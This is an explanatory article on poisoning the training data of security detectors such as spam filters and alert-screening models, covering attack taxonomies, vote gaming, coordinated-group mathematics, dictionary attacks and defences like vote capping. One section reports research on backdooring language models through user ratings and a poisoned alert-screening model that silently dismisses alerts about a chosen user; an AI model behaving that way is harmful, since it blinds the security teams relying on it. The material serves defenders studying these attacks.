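# Protecting the data that AI security systems learn from

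## How security systems learn, and where their data can be corrupted

Many programs that protect computers and networks, such as spam filters, malware classifiers, intrusion detectors and website firewalls, learn from examples what an attack looks like. Each of these can contain a detector, a learned model that decides whether an email, file, request or event is malicious. Engineers build or update a detector using examples called training data. In many systems, every example has a label classifying it as, for instance, "spam" or "benign". Poisoning means adding to or altering the training data so that the detector learns what an attacker wants it to learn.

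Research on poisoning began in security. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote signatures for computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008. Security was an obvious place to start because detectors have to learn from hostile material, which attackers supply. When a web firewall learns its rules from live traffic, everyone who sends a request contributes to the training data. *WAPP* (2026), a study of such firewalls, therefore counts the training population as part of the attack surface.

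### One email filter, from message to retraining

SpamAssassin is an open-source mail filter whose learning process is easy to follow. Anyone who knows an email address can send a message to it. The filter tests the message's header and body against a set of rules and assigns points, and a higher total means the message looks more like spam. It also uses a Bayesian classifier, which judges a message by its words and must be trained on labelled mail.

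The filter's own rules supply some of the labels, with no human involved. By default, the learned Bayesian component trains on a message as legitimate mail if it scores below 0.1 and as spam if it scores above 12.0. To be learned as spam, a message must also score at least 3 points from its header and 3 from its body. The component does not learn from messages that score between the two thresholds. The program leaves the component's own result out of this score, so the component does not simply learn to repeat its own classifications.

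People supply other labels. A mailbox owner can run a training command over a folder of sorted mail. According to the manual for SpamAssassin's *sa-learn*, training requires both spam and legitimate messages, since one kind alone has no effect. Debian's *sa-learn* manual explains that users can correct a mistake by running the command again with the right label, which makes the program forget the wrong one. In a large webmail service, this step happens on the provider's systems. Google's *Report spam in Gmail* page states that Google receives a copy of each message users report and may analyze it. Stalwart's *Automatic learning* page lists more sources for its mail server, including spam traps (addresses that no real correspondent uses), public blocklists, the recipient's own replies and, if the administrator switches the option on, some of the confident verdicts of a separate AI classifier.

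Training comes next, and for a filter of this kind it is mostly counting. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) describes the procedure in SpamBayes, another open-source filter. SpamBayes gives every token (a word or other string of characters) a score that estimates how likely a message containing it is to be spam. For a new message, it combines the token scores as if the tokens were independent, compares the result with two thresholds, and returns "spam", "ham" (legitimate mail) or "unsure".

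Suppose the training mail consists of 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 legitimate ones, and "invoice" appears in 40 of the spam messages and 10 of the legitimate ones. Ignoring statistical smoothing, the word's score is 40 out of 50, or 0.8. An attacker who adds 30 harmless messages containing "invoice" to the legitimate mail lowers the score to about 0.5, so the word no longer indicates either spam or legitimate mail. The poisoning rate, the share of the training data that the attacker controls, is about 1.5% in this example.

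Barreno and colleagues also give the general form of the calculation, which covers many detectors besides spam filters. The training program searches for the model $f$ that minimizes

$$\sum_{(x,y)} \ell(y, f(x)) + \lambda\,\rho(f)$$

Here $x$ is an example and $y$ its label, $\ell$ is a penalty for getting that example wrong, $\rho$ is a penalty for complexity, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two penalties. The expression has no term for who supplied an example, so unless engineers add one, a message from an attacker counts as much as one from a colleague.

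Engineers then usually test the new model on labelled mail that they kept out of training. They count false positives (harmless items flagged as malicious) and false negatives (malicious items passed as harmless), and release the model if both are low enough. If the test mail came through the same inbox as the training mail, it may also contain planted messages.

Once a spam filter is released, its decisions affect the data it is next trained on. Some people report spam that reaches their inbox, but they may never notice a legitimate message in the spam folder, so nobody corrects its label. Users therefore correct the two kinds of error at different rates, even when there is no attacker.

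### Learning without labels, and the need to retrain

The filter above uses supervised learning, in which every training example has a label. Much network monitoring instead uses anomaly detectors. An anomaly detector computes a baseline, or description of normal activity, from whatever it records during a learning window, which may be a period of time or a number of examples. It then flags events that are too far from the baseline. For example, a monitor might spend two weeks recording how much data each office computer sends at night, then raise an alarm when one sends fifty times its usual amount.

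Nobody labels the activity in the two-week learning window, but its presence there has the same effect as labeling it "normal". An attacker active during that window does not have to deceive a user or an analyst about any particular event.

Both kinds of detector depend on new data coming from the same distribution as the data they learned from, which Barreno and colleagues call the stationarity assumption. Ordinary changes in the data break this assumption even without an attacker. SpamAssassin's developers tell users to train the filter on new messages regularly because otherwise its data "become stale". Fernando and Komninos (2026), in *Evaluating and Combatting the Impact of Concept Drift*, set out to measure how much learned email detectors degrade as spam and phishing change, and how retraining and similar measures can limit the loss.

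Anomaly detectors also go out of date. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of detectors that monitor industrial plants for attacks. A plant's signals drift as it operates, so engineers often retrain the detector on recent readings. An attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors during retraining, and the retrained detector then misses the real attack. Not retraining the detector would prevent this, but its baseline would fit the plant less well every month.

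### Where an outsider can act

DARPA (2025), the US military's research agency, marked the points of attack on a diagram of a battlefield AI system. An adversary could manipulate the sensors or the environment they record, enter the database, or alter the model directly. The same approach gives the following points of attack for the email filter.

| Stage | What an outsider might do | Access it takes |
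|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Send messages that will become training examples | Add-only |
| Labelling | File false reports from user accounts | Add-only |
| Labelling | Change the labels that a contractor produces | Write |
| Storage | Edit, delete or relabel saved messages | Write |
| Training | Alter the training code or a software library it uses | Write |
| Testing | Get planted messages into the test mail | Add-only or write |
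| Release | Swap or modify the finished model | Write |
| Use | Disguise a message so that the filter misjudges it | None to the training process |

Organizations that hire outside services to label their private datasets can easily overlook the risk this creates. An adversary can poison the data by modifying the labels the service generates, according to the *Data* entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a US non-profit.

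The right-hand column matters more than the left. An attacker with add-only access can put new material into the stream by sending mail, generating traffic or uploading files, as any member of the public can. The honest examples remain, so the attacker has to outweigh them. Often somebody else also decides the label. Barreno and colleagues note that when a defender carefully labels training data by hand, it can be safe to assume that the attacker does not choose the labels. A false spam report is a borderline case because it changes how the system treats an existing message, but any user can make one, and other users' reports can outvote it.

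An attacker with write access can change data the system has already stored, which removes most of the limits on the attack. They can delete legitimate examples that contradict the planted ones, or flip the labels on a few hundred well-chosen messages without sending any mail. But write access usually requires a break-in, a corrupt insider or a compromised supplier, and conventional security methods have been used against all three for decades. Vassilev and colleagues group inserting and modifying training samples together as "training data control", but it helps to separate the two when choosing a defence.

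In 1993, Michael Kearns and Ming Li proved a limit on how much corrupted training data a learner can tolerate, a result that Barreno and colleagues summarize. Kearns and Li considered an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction $\beta$ of the training examples, and a learner that must, with high probability, reach an error rate of at most $\varepsilon$. In general, the attacker can prevent this if $\beta \geq \varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If a detector may err on 1% of items, controlling just under 1% of its training data is enough. This is a worst-case result within one formal model of learning, and real attackers rarely have arbitrary control over their share of the data. Even so, it suggests that a defender who wants very low error rates can tolerate very little contamination.

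### Two meanings of integrity

People who protect data use "integrity" to mean either that data have not changed since they were recorded or that they gave a fair picture of the world at the time. Data can have one of these properties without the other.

A spammer might send a company 500 messages written to mislead its filter. The mail server saves each one exactly as it came and computes its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the file changes. A year later all 500 hashes still match, so the archive has perfect integrity in the first sense, even though the messages were misleading when they arrived. In a second kind of attack, an intruder relabels part of an archive of honest mail, corrupting data that were sound when the server recorded them. Hashes that cover the labels, and that the intruder cannot replace, will expose the relabeling, but they cannot expose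 the spammer's attack because those messages have not changed since the server saved them.

Official guidance tends to use one name for both keeping data unaltered and keeping it free of poisoned examples. SPARTA's *On-Board Values Obfuscation* (2022), part of the Aerospace Corporation's catalogue of attacks on spacecraft, recommends a countermeasure called "Machine Learning Data Integrity", which includes both preventing unauthorized changes to data and detecting suspicious inputs before training. These are different jobs that need different tools. Vassilev and colleagues are clearer about the order of work. They recommend removing the poisoned examples first, then protecting the cleaned dataset with records of its origin and proofs that nobody has altered it. Protecting the dataset first would preserve the poisoned examples.

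"Integrity" also has a third sense in the research literature. Barreno and colleagues call an attack an "Integrity" attack if it lets hostile material past the detector, whether or not the data was altered.

### Classifying the attacks

That usage belongs to a classification by Barreno and colleagues, who sort attacks along three axes. The first is whether the attacker influences training (a Causative attack) or only exploits the weaknesses of a finished detector (Exploratory). The second is whether the attack produces false negatives, which let harmful items in (Integrity), or denies service, usually through false positives that keep harmless items out (Availability). The third is whether the attacker is interested in one particular item (Targeted) or a broad class of them (Indiscriminate). Together the axes give eight classes, although they regard each axis, especially the third, as a spectrum.

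The paper illustrates these classes with attacks on spam filters. In a Causative Integrity attack, a spammer first sends innocuous messages that use many of the same words as the planned spam, in a different order. A filter that only counts words cannot distinguish the two, so if it retrains on the innocuous messages as legitimate mail before the spam campaign begins, the spam gets through. In a Causative Availability attack, the spammer fills spam with words from normal business mail, and the filter starts to block normal business mail. The paper reports a test of this attack on SpamBayes. Such an attack is Targeted if, for example, the spammer wants to stop one competitor's orders from arriving, and Indiscriminate if the spammer wants to make the filter so irritating that its owner turns it off.

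Exploratory attacks don't change the training data. A spammer might replace telltale words with synonyms until a message gets past the filter (Integrity), or forge the victim's address as the sender of a huge mailing so that bounces and angry replies flood the victim's inbox (Availability).

Barreno and colleagues also describe the first axis as a game with a set order of moves. In the Exploratory game, the defender picks a learning method and trains on data that the attacker has not touched, and the attacker then chooses what to send. In the Causative game, the attacker also gets a move before training, so the defender's method has to cope with bad data without knowing which data are bad.

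NIST's current vocabulary, in the 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues, divides the same territory more finely.

| NIST term | Meaning | Plain example |
|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | The attacker controls part of the training data | Sending mail that a filter will learn from |
| Model poisoning | The attacker controls the model or its parameters | A supplier ships a detector with altered parameters |
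| Availability poisoning | The detector gets worse on nearly everything | A filter blocks so much real mail that staff disable it |
| Targeted poisoning | The detector errs on a few chosen items | One particular fraudulent invoice passes |
| Backdoor poisoning | The detector errs whenever an input carries a chosen pattern, the trigger | Any malware file with a certain harmless-looking section passes |
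| Label flipping | The attacker supplies wrong labels | Fake accounts mark spam as "not spam" |
| Clean-label poisoning | The attacker controls examples but not their labels | Someone uploads crafted files that antivirus engines then label |

The two schemes define integrity and availability attacks differently. Barreno and colleagues would call an attack that makes a filter block one competitor's orders a Targeted Availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues class targeted poisoning as an "integrity violation", because the detector produces the output the attacker wants, and reserve "availability breakdown" for attacks that disrupt other people's access to the service. It is safer to state which error the attacker wants to cause.

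Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. But they list documented attempts, including several large efforts around 2016 in which attackers sent millions of emails to poison Gmail's spam classifier. These attacks relied on the classifier being continuously updated.

*Poison AI/ML Training for Evasion*, an entry in MITRE's D3FEND knowledge base of defensive techniques, uses text from SPARTA. It covers attacks that manipulate the training data of security monitoring so that the model treats hostile behaviour as normal or flags harmless patterns instead. Suppose a ground station learns which command sequences are routine for a satellite. An intruder who issues odd but harmless commands during the learning period can get them into the baseline, so a hostile command of the same form later raises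 no alarm. According to SPARTA, the operator installs the corrupted model as a routine update.

MITRE's more general definition, *Poison Training Data*, covers modifying a dataset or its labels, either through the supply chain or after gaining access to the system. An intruder who uses a stolen password to relabel stored malware as benign is a clear example. A spammer who sends mail to an inbox whose filter trains on incoming messages fits the definition less well, because the spammer hasn't compromised a supplier or broken into the system.

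## False reports and votes from user accounts

A large mail provider cannot pay people to read and label all its users' mail, so it relies on users to label messages by clicking "report spam" or, for a message in the spam folder, "not spam". Someone who controls enough accounts can therefore choose some of the labels.

A provider can train on each message paired with the label its recipient gave it. It can also add up the votes on every copy of a message, or on everything from one sending address, and give the whole group the winning label. An attacker needs more votes to change a group's label, but the change then affects thousands of messages. A provider might also label a delivered message legitimate if nobody reports it.

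Company security teams produce labels in a similar way. Analysts in a security operations centre monitor an organization's computers, review alerts, and either dismiss them or escalate them for investigation. A model that screens later alerts can learn from those decisions.

### Where false votes come from

An attacker can register fake accounts. In a 2012 talk, Google's abuse team said that after Gmail opened sign-ups to everyone, teams of people began solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to stop programs from registering, for $1 per thousand. Within months, more than half of the mail leaving Gmail was spam. Google's responses included automated risk checks at sign-up, phone verification for suspect accounts and operations against people who sold accounts.

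Attackers who steal accounts avoid the sign-up checks. In 2011, eWeek's *Cyber-Criminals Shift to Compromised Web Mail Accounts for Spam Delivery* reported that criminals were using malware and phishing to take over legitimate mailboxes. They sent only a little spam from each one, because the provider would shut down an account whose volume suddenly jumped. A stolen account is also useful for voting, since it may have years of ordinary activity on record.

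The votes can also come from real people using their own accounts. Some do it for money. *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025) discusses "shilling", in which people post fake positive reviews, often for payment. Others join a campaign because they dislike the target. An attacker can also deceive people, for example with an email that promises a refund to anyone who moves it out of the spam folder. These votes are hard to detect because the accounts are real.

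### Vote gaming in webmail

*Spam or ham?* (Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2011) studied four months of voting data from a large webmail provider. It found that spammers used bots, or automated programs, to control large collections of stolen accounts. The bots sent spam from these accounts and voted "not spam" on spam that arrived in them. As a result, the provider mislabelled spam as legitimate, and the addresses that sent it could keep sending for longer. The paper calls this a vote gaming attack.

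Ramachandran and colleagues reported that existing detection methods could not find these accounts. This is probably because methods designed to catch spam-sending bots have little evidence to use when an account mostly votes. Such an account may send almost nothing, and any single wrong vote could be an honest mistake. The attack is visible only when many accounts are compared and found to behave alike. The team's method clustered accounts and detected 1.1 million that were potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They described it as nearly ten times more effective than the clustering methods then used against spam-sending bots.

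If the 0.17% rate is the share of honest accounts that the method wrongly flags, a webmail provider with 100 million honest users would flag 170,000 of them. Locking that many people out of their email would do serious harm, but ignoring their spam votes would hardly affect them. A provider therefore needs much less evidence to ignore an account's votes than to close the account.

### The attempts on Gmail, and reports used as weapons

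Several years later, spammers used the same tactic against Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of spam as "not spam" to try to mislead Gmail's filter. They made at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein calls this "model skewing" because the false reports are meant to shift the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it blocks.

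Bursztein does not report whether any of the four attempts let more spam through. Gmail's filter combined a reputation system, a large linear classifier, a deep learning classifier and some undisclosed techniques, so an attacker who shifted one component would not necessarily change the final decision. That protection is weaker if several components learn from the same reports.

Attackers also use feedback to make a system penalize legitimate content. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and gives the example of a group of users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017 to lower its ranking in the Apple and Google app stores. Another example is a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor.

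An attacker could do the same to a mail filter by reporting a shop's order confirmations as spam until the filter sends them to the spam folder. Customers may never notice them there, so these false labels can last longer than false "not spam" labels, which let unwanted mail into inboxes, where people can report it.

Bursztein recommends against penalizing anyone automatically in response to user feedback. A service should first assess whether the feedback is authentic, then combine it with other signals. It also shouldn't assume that whoever benefits from fake votes paid for them. Google had seen many cases of attackers promoting legitimate content, either to cover their tracks or to get innocent users penalized. If a service automatically punished anyone who received fake likes, an attacker could buy fake likes for a rival.

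A filter that retrains on user reports creates the same loop, but more slowly. After enough false reports, the next version blocks the shop's mail without anyone having decided to punish the shop.

### Analysts' decisions on alerts

An outsider can't open an account in a company's security operations centre. To control an analyst's decisions, an attacker has to steal the analyst's login, bribe someone or deceive the analyst about an alert. But a centre has few analysts, so each decision can have far more influence than one vote among millions.

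*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) describes a system that learns from analysts' everyday decisions at a large company. A language model screens alerts by following written instructions, and the system repeatedly revises those instructions after comparing the model's verdicts with the analysts'. The system accepts a final version only if, in a test on 100 past alerts, the model escalates every alert that the analysts escalated. If several versions pass, the system picks the most accurate.

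This test depends on very few labels. In one set of 100 alerts about suspicious access to Windows credentials, analysts had escalated only eight. In one run, the system produced instructions that were 94% accurate but missed one of the eight, so they failed the test. If an analyst had wrongly dismissed that alert, the same instructions would have caught all seven remaining threats and passed. Chen and colleagues assume that nobody manipulates the alerts or the labels, so their results do not cover this case.

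Honest analysts make mistakes too, especially when tired. Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 core studies in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* and warn that labels produced under fatigue may carry analysts' biases into the model. They cite one large organization where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to true attacks. At that rate, an analyst who dismissed every alert would be right about 99.99% of the time, and one false dismissal would be very hard to notice.

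There is little research on attackers who deliberately exploit this route. Ndichu and colleagues found that researchers rarely test alert-screening systems against adversaries. They also identified the lack of an auditable way to feed analysts' decisions back into detectors without creating blind spots that an attacker controls.

The closest work is *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (2025), in which an alert-screening model learns to dismiss alerts about one user, "Alice". In the paper's scenario, the model looks like an improvement because a security team tries it for a few months, sees far fewer false alarms and misses almost no real threats. The attacker poisons the model's fine-tuning (additional training on a specific task) directly, not through analysts' decisions, so the paper doesn't show how many false dismissals would produce the same blind spot.

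### Experiments with ratings of language models

Better measurements exist for chatbots, whose developers also train on user feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues at MIT (2025) tested in *LLM Hypnosis* what an ordinary user could teach a language model through prompts and thumbs-up or thumbs-down votes. Such a user cannot access the training data or write the model's answers.

The attacker asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then approves the answer when it is false. If the developer later trains on these ratings, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement, even when nobody asks it to choose. The randomness matters because the attacker can't approve a statement the model never produces, and training would change little if the model always produced it. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open model, produced the attacker's statement about 47% of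 the time, and the much more capable GPT-5 did so 43% of the time. The researchers did not train GPT-5 on the resulting votes.

The main training experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and 2,000 rated examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. For comparison, the team also let the attacker insert the false answers directly into the training data. The table shows how often the trained model gave the attacker's answer, first when it had to pick one of two options and then when it answered freely.

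| Attacker's access | What the attacker taught | Choice of two answers | Free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access to training data | A false claim | 97% | 93% |
| Prompts and votes | An invented animal exists | 51–65%, up from 5% | Reverted to its original answer |
| Prompts and votes | False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | Reverted to its original answer |
| Prompts and votes | An insecure way to write code | 53% | 60% |

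With only prompts and votes, the attacker could rarely make the model produce an invented fact on its own. Even when the team poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the false claim appeared in only 16% of free-form answers. The attack on code worked much better, and the trained model switched off a standard security check in 60% of its solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model favor a behavior it has already learned than to replace its existing knowledge.

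This matters for security because a detector's task is more like the one in the code experiment than the one in the invented animal experiment. A detector can already return both "malicious" and "benign", so false feedback only has to change which verdict it tends to return for certain inputs. None of the experiments trained a detector, though, so this comparison is untested.

The financial news experiments also tested whether honest feedback would dilute the attack. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time. The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The team attributes this to the poisoned examples all pushing the model in one direction, while ordinary ratings mostly concern other subjects and don't counteract them.

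These percentages may not hold for a commercial service. The team trained only small open models, on datasets that simulated user feedback, and commercial developers may have safeguards that the experiments didn't include. Most results come from one training method, KTO. With DPO, another common method, the effect was much smaller, at 11% on the two-option test relative to the untrained model and 5% of free answers. One user would also have to cast hundreds of coordinated votes, which a service can limit.

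### Capping, weighting and clustering votes

The defences Bursztein recommends include limiting how many examples each user can contribute. Suppose 1,000 honest users each cast one vote on mail from a particular sender, while an attacker casts 100 votes from each of twenty accounts. The attacker has 2,000 of the 3,000 votes, or 67%. If the provider counts at most five votes from each account, all the honest votes still count, but the attacker has only 100 of 1,100 votes, or 9%.

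In general, if the attacker has $m$ accounts, the cap is $c$ votes per account, and honest users cast $H$ votes within the cap, then the attacker's maximum share is

$$\frac{mc}{mc + H}$$

The provider sets the cap $c$, but the attacker can increase the number of accounts $m$. With a cap of five, 400 accounts are enough to get back to 67%. With a cap of one, the strictest possible, it takes 2,000. Ramachandran and colleagues detected 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts at a single provider. An attacker on that scale could outnumber a million honest voters with one vote per account, which no cap would prevent.

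Another option is to reduce the weight of each additional vote from the same account. If an account's first vote counts fully, its second counts half, its third a quarter and so on, no account can contribute more than two full votes. The twenty accounts would have a combined weight of about 40, or 4% of the total. But an account that votes only once would still have full weight.

A reputation system instead gives more weight to accounts with a good record. The provider might count a new account's votes at one tenth of normal weight until the account has been active for some time and its reports have agreed with verdicts the provider reached independently. The next table shows the attacker's share of the total when each measure is used alone and established accounts cast 1,000 honest votes.

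| Measure | 20 new accounts, 100 votes each | 2,000 new accounts, 1 vote each | 2,000 stolen established accounts, 1 vote each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| At most five votes per account | 9% | 67% | 67% |
| Each further vote counts half as much | 4% | 67% | 67% |
| New accounts count one tenth | 17% | 17% | 67% |

Weighting reports and votes by reputation helps against newly registered accounts, although honest newcomers also lose influence. It does not stop an attacker who steals an established account, because the attacker also gains its reputation. An attacker can also build a reputation by reporting obvious spam correctly for months, then use it to give weight to a few false votes.

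The provider needs to look at accounts together to counter large numbers of stolen ones. Accounts that work for the same spammer have to vote on the same campaigns, and they may also vote within minutes of each other or log in from the same network addresses. Clustering groups accounts that share such habits. If the provider puts all 2,000 stolen accounts in one cluster and gives that cluster the weight of five votes, the attacker's share of the vote falls from 67% to 0.5%.

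An attacker can make clustering harder by spreading logins across networks, voting at random times and mixing in honest votes. These steps take effort and reduce the number of false votes in each campaign. Clustering can also harm honest users, since thousands of customers who are angry at the same company may report its mail on the same day for good reason. A paid or incited crowd can look very similar to them.

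These defences make false votes harder to cast, and they work best together. Bursztein also advises against giving too much weight to errors that users report, and recommends testing each new model before release, both in a trial on real traffic and against a curated set of examples.

### What a coordinated minority can achieve

The 9% in the example loses a majority vote, but it may still do harm when the votes become training data for a detector. A detector learns how particular features relate to labels, so an attacker who uses a rare feature only has to outweigh the honest examples that contain it.

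Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, worked out how large a coordinated group has to be to influence a learning algorithm. They were thinking of gig workers who might organize to influence the platform that ranks them, and they describe their approach as "decidedly not adversarial", but the mathematics is the same if one spammer controls the whole group.

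In their model, a group supplies a fraction $\alpha$ of the training data. Its members add a signal, such as an unusual character, to their examples and give those examples a label of their choice. Let $\xi$ be the share of ordinary examples that already carry the signal. Let $\Delta$, which is at most 1, measure how strongly the ordinary data favour a different label for such examples. If the learner makes the best possible use of its training data, the group's success rate $S$ satisfies

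$$S(\alpha) \geq 1 - \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\Delta\,\xi$$

Here $S$ is the share of items that get the group's chosen label once the signal has been added. This version assumes an ideal learner. The full result adds a term for imperfect learners, which Hardt and colleagues corrected in a 2024 revision.

Suppose one ordinary message in 10,000 contains the signal ($\xi = 0.0001$), and assume the worst case for the group, $\Delta = 1$. A group that supplies 0.1% of the training data will then succeed at least 90% of the time. In a dataset of a million messages, the group needs about 1,000 examples, compared with roughly 100 ordinary messages that contain the signal. If each account can submit at most five reports, 200 accounts could supply those 1,000 examples. A smaller group could achieve the same success rate if the signal were rarer.

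Hardt and colleagues tested the theory on nearly 30,000 CVs from a platform for freelancers. They used 25,000 of them to train a small language model, DistilBERT, to predict each person's IT skills. In some of these training CVs, they inserted an unusual dash after every 20 words and changed the label to a skill they had chosen. They could reliably control the model's predictions by altering less than 0.5% of the training data, or fewer than 125 CVs. The method succeeded less often when the model had less training, so making a model fit its data more closely can also make it easier to manipulate.

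Large groups are hard to organize because each member is tempted to let the others do the work. Hardt and colleagues discuss this problem for workers, but a spammer who controls thousands of stolen accounts does not have it. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) analyses another advantage of coordination. Members can pool their data to estimate in advance which strategy will work, and larger groups get better estimates. Per-account caps illustrate the same paper's point that an algorithm can resist manipulation by any single participant and still be vulnerable to a group.

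Other researchers have extended the theory to more complex settings. *Crowding Out The Noise* (2025) covers a company that trains with differential privacy, which limits how much any one example can affect the model. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (2026) covers several groups acting at once, as rival spammers might.

The theory assumes that the learner accepts every example, which gives the group an advantage it would not always have in practice. A mail provider can look for the signal. If a rare feature suddenly appears in 1,000 "not spam" reports and almost all of them come from one cluster of accounts, the provider can leave those reports out of training. To do this, it has to check the reports behind individual patterns as well as each account's total number of votes.

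Changing labels made the group much more powerful. When Hardt and colleagues let it change only the text of CVs that already had the chosen label, it needed about 10% of those CVs, or between 1% and 5% of the whole dataset. It could then get the label onto the model's list of predictions, but couldn't consistently make it the top prediction. The group achieved the top prediction much more often when the researchers randomized even a small fraction of the training labels. Honest users' mistakes could help an attacker in the same way, by weakening the evidence that competes with a false pattern.

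## Attack messages that honest users label correctly

A spammer can corrupt a filter without anyone filing a false report. If the spammer fills junk mail with ordinary business words, employees who correctly mark it as spam teach the filter to block real business mail. Capping or weighting users' votes would not help, because the votes are honest and correct.

In the early 2000s people in the anti-spam business disagreed about whether poisoning was a real threat to Bayesian filters. Graham-Cumming reviewed the evidence in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) and noticed that companies selling Bayesian filters dismissed the threat while companies selling other kinds warned about it. Most published tests concerned evasion, in which a spammer adds innocent words to a message to get that message delivered. But in 2004 Stern, Mason and Shepherd reported tests of poisoning, in which they added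 common English words to the spam that a filter trained on. The filter's precision, meaning the share of messages it called spam that really were spam, fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

Graham-Cumming also tried a new attack, which flooded the filter with spam containing only made-up words. The filter estimated how typical a word was of spam from the share of spam messages that contained it, so the flood would lower the estimate for every real spam word. The attack worked, but it took 341,700 extra messages to get 101 of 3,417 spam messages delivered. Graham-Cumming concluded that poisoning was real, "but either impractical or defeatable".

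Some advice from this period was to retrain filters regularly. This is good advice against evasion, because the filter learns the spammer's new vocabulary. But it can backfire when an attack aims to cause false positives, because the attack takes effect when the filter is retrained.

### How one word's score changes

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008) that about a hundred messages could be enough to subvert a spam filter. They imagined an organization that runs SpamBayes for all its staff and retrains it regularly, perhaps weekly, on everyone's mail. The attacker can write any message body but cannot choose the headers, and the organization always labels the attacker's messages as spam when it trains the filter.

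Labelling mail by hand does not keep attack messages out of the training data, because they really are spam and users label them correctly. An organization that trains its filter only on the filter's mistakes is harder to attack, but Nelson and colleagues thought an attacker might be able to write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

SpamBayes calculates the score of a token $w$ from two proportions, the share of spam that contains it and the share of legitimate mail that does:

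$$P(w) = \frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S + N_H(w)/N_H}$$

$N_S$ and $N_H$ are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training data, and $N_S(w)$ and $N_H(w)$ are the numbers of each that contain the word $w$. The score ranges from 0, for a word that has appeared only in legitimate mail, to 1, for a word that has appeared only in spam. Dividing by the totals corrects for having more of one kind of mail than the other.

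Take 5,000 spam messages and 5,000 legitimate ones, and a word that appears in five of the legitimate messages and in no spam. Its score is 0. The attacker now sends 101 messages containing the word, and users correctly label them as spam. There are 5,101 spam messages, 101 of them contain the word, and the score becomes

$$\frac{101/5101}{101/5101 + 5/5000} \approx 0.95$$

The same 101 messages have very different effects on rare and common words.

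| Legitimate messages with the word | Spam messages with the word | Score before | Score after 101 attack messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

To make a word neutral, the attacker needs roughly as many attack messages as there are legitimate messages containing it, so a word that appears in five legitimate messages takes about five attack messages. Many of the words that identify a company's real mail, such as the names of clients, products and colleagues, are this rare.

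SpamBayes has some protection against flukes. It blends each score with a neutral starting value, so that a word seen once does not decide the outcome:

$$f(w) = \frac{s}{s+N(w)}\,x + \frac{N(w)}{s+N(w)}\,P(w)$$

Here $N(w)$ is the number of training messages that contain the word, $x$ is the starting value and $s$ is its weight. With the default settings of $x = 0.5$ and $s = 1$, the word in the example still rises to 0.95, but from 0.08 instead of 0. This smoothing reduces the effect of one odd message but has almost no effect on a hundred of them.

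To judge a new message, SpamBayes picks at most 150 tokens, the ones whose scores are furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. It combines them into

$$I = \frac{1 + H - S}{2}$$

where $H$ approaches 1 when the chosen scores are high overall and $S$ approaches 1 when they are low. By default the filter calls a message legitimate if $I$ is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and "unsure" in between. A rare word that the attacker has moved from 0.08 to 0.95 is still extreme enough to be among the 150, but it now counts against the message.

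### The dictionary attack

An attacker can best raise the scores of future legitimate mail by putting as many words as possible into each attack message. Nelson and colleagues explain that this works because including one word does not interfere with the score of another, and raising a word's score never lowers the score of a message that contains it. The ideal attack message would therefore contain every possible token. Such a message is impossible to send, but an attacker who knows only what language the victim uses can approximate it with a dictionary.

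The team tested this by training the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection of 92,189 emails built around the archive of the energy company Enron. One version of the attack used an English dictionary of 98,568 words, and another used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, a network of discussion groups. With 101 attack messages, about 1% of the training data, the Usenet version made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate mail.

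That figure counts "unsure" as an error, which is reasonable because the user then has to sort the mail by hand. The Usenet list was more effective than the dictionary because it included slang and common misspellings. In a later rerun by members of the team, the dictionary caused errors on 18% of legitimate mail, and a simulated message containing every token caused errors on 96%.

The 1% is a share of messages, and the attack messages were much longer than honest ones. Nelson and colleagues point out that when attack mail reached 2% of messages, the Usenet version contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail together, and the dictionary version 7 times as many. The attacker therefore controlled about 86% of the training data, measured in tokens. The ratios also imply that an average honest message had fewer than 300 tokens and that each attack message was more than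 300 times as long.

In *interesting paper*, a post to the SpamBayes mailing list, Mason (2008) suggested limiting how many tokens the filter learns from each message. With a limit of 1,000, the filter would learn only about 1% of the attacker's word list from each dictionary message. The attacker could spread the list over more messages, but would need about a hundred times as many for the same effect. Mason, who had co-written the 2004 report on common words, said spammers had not used such attacks in the four years since.

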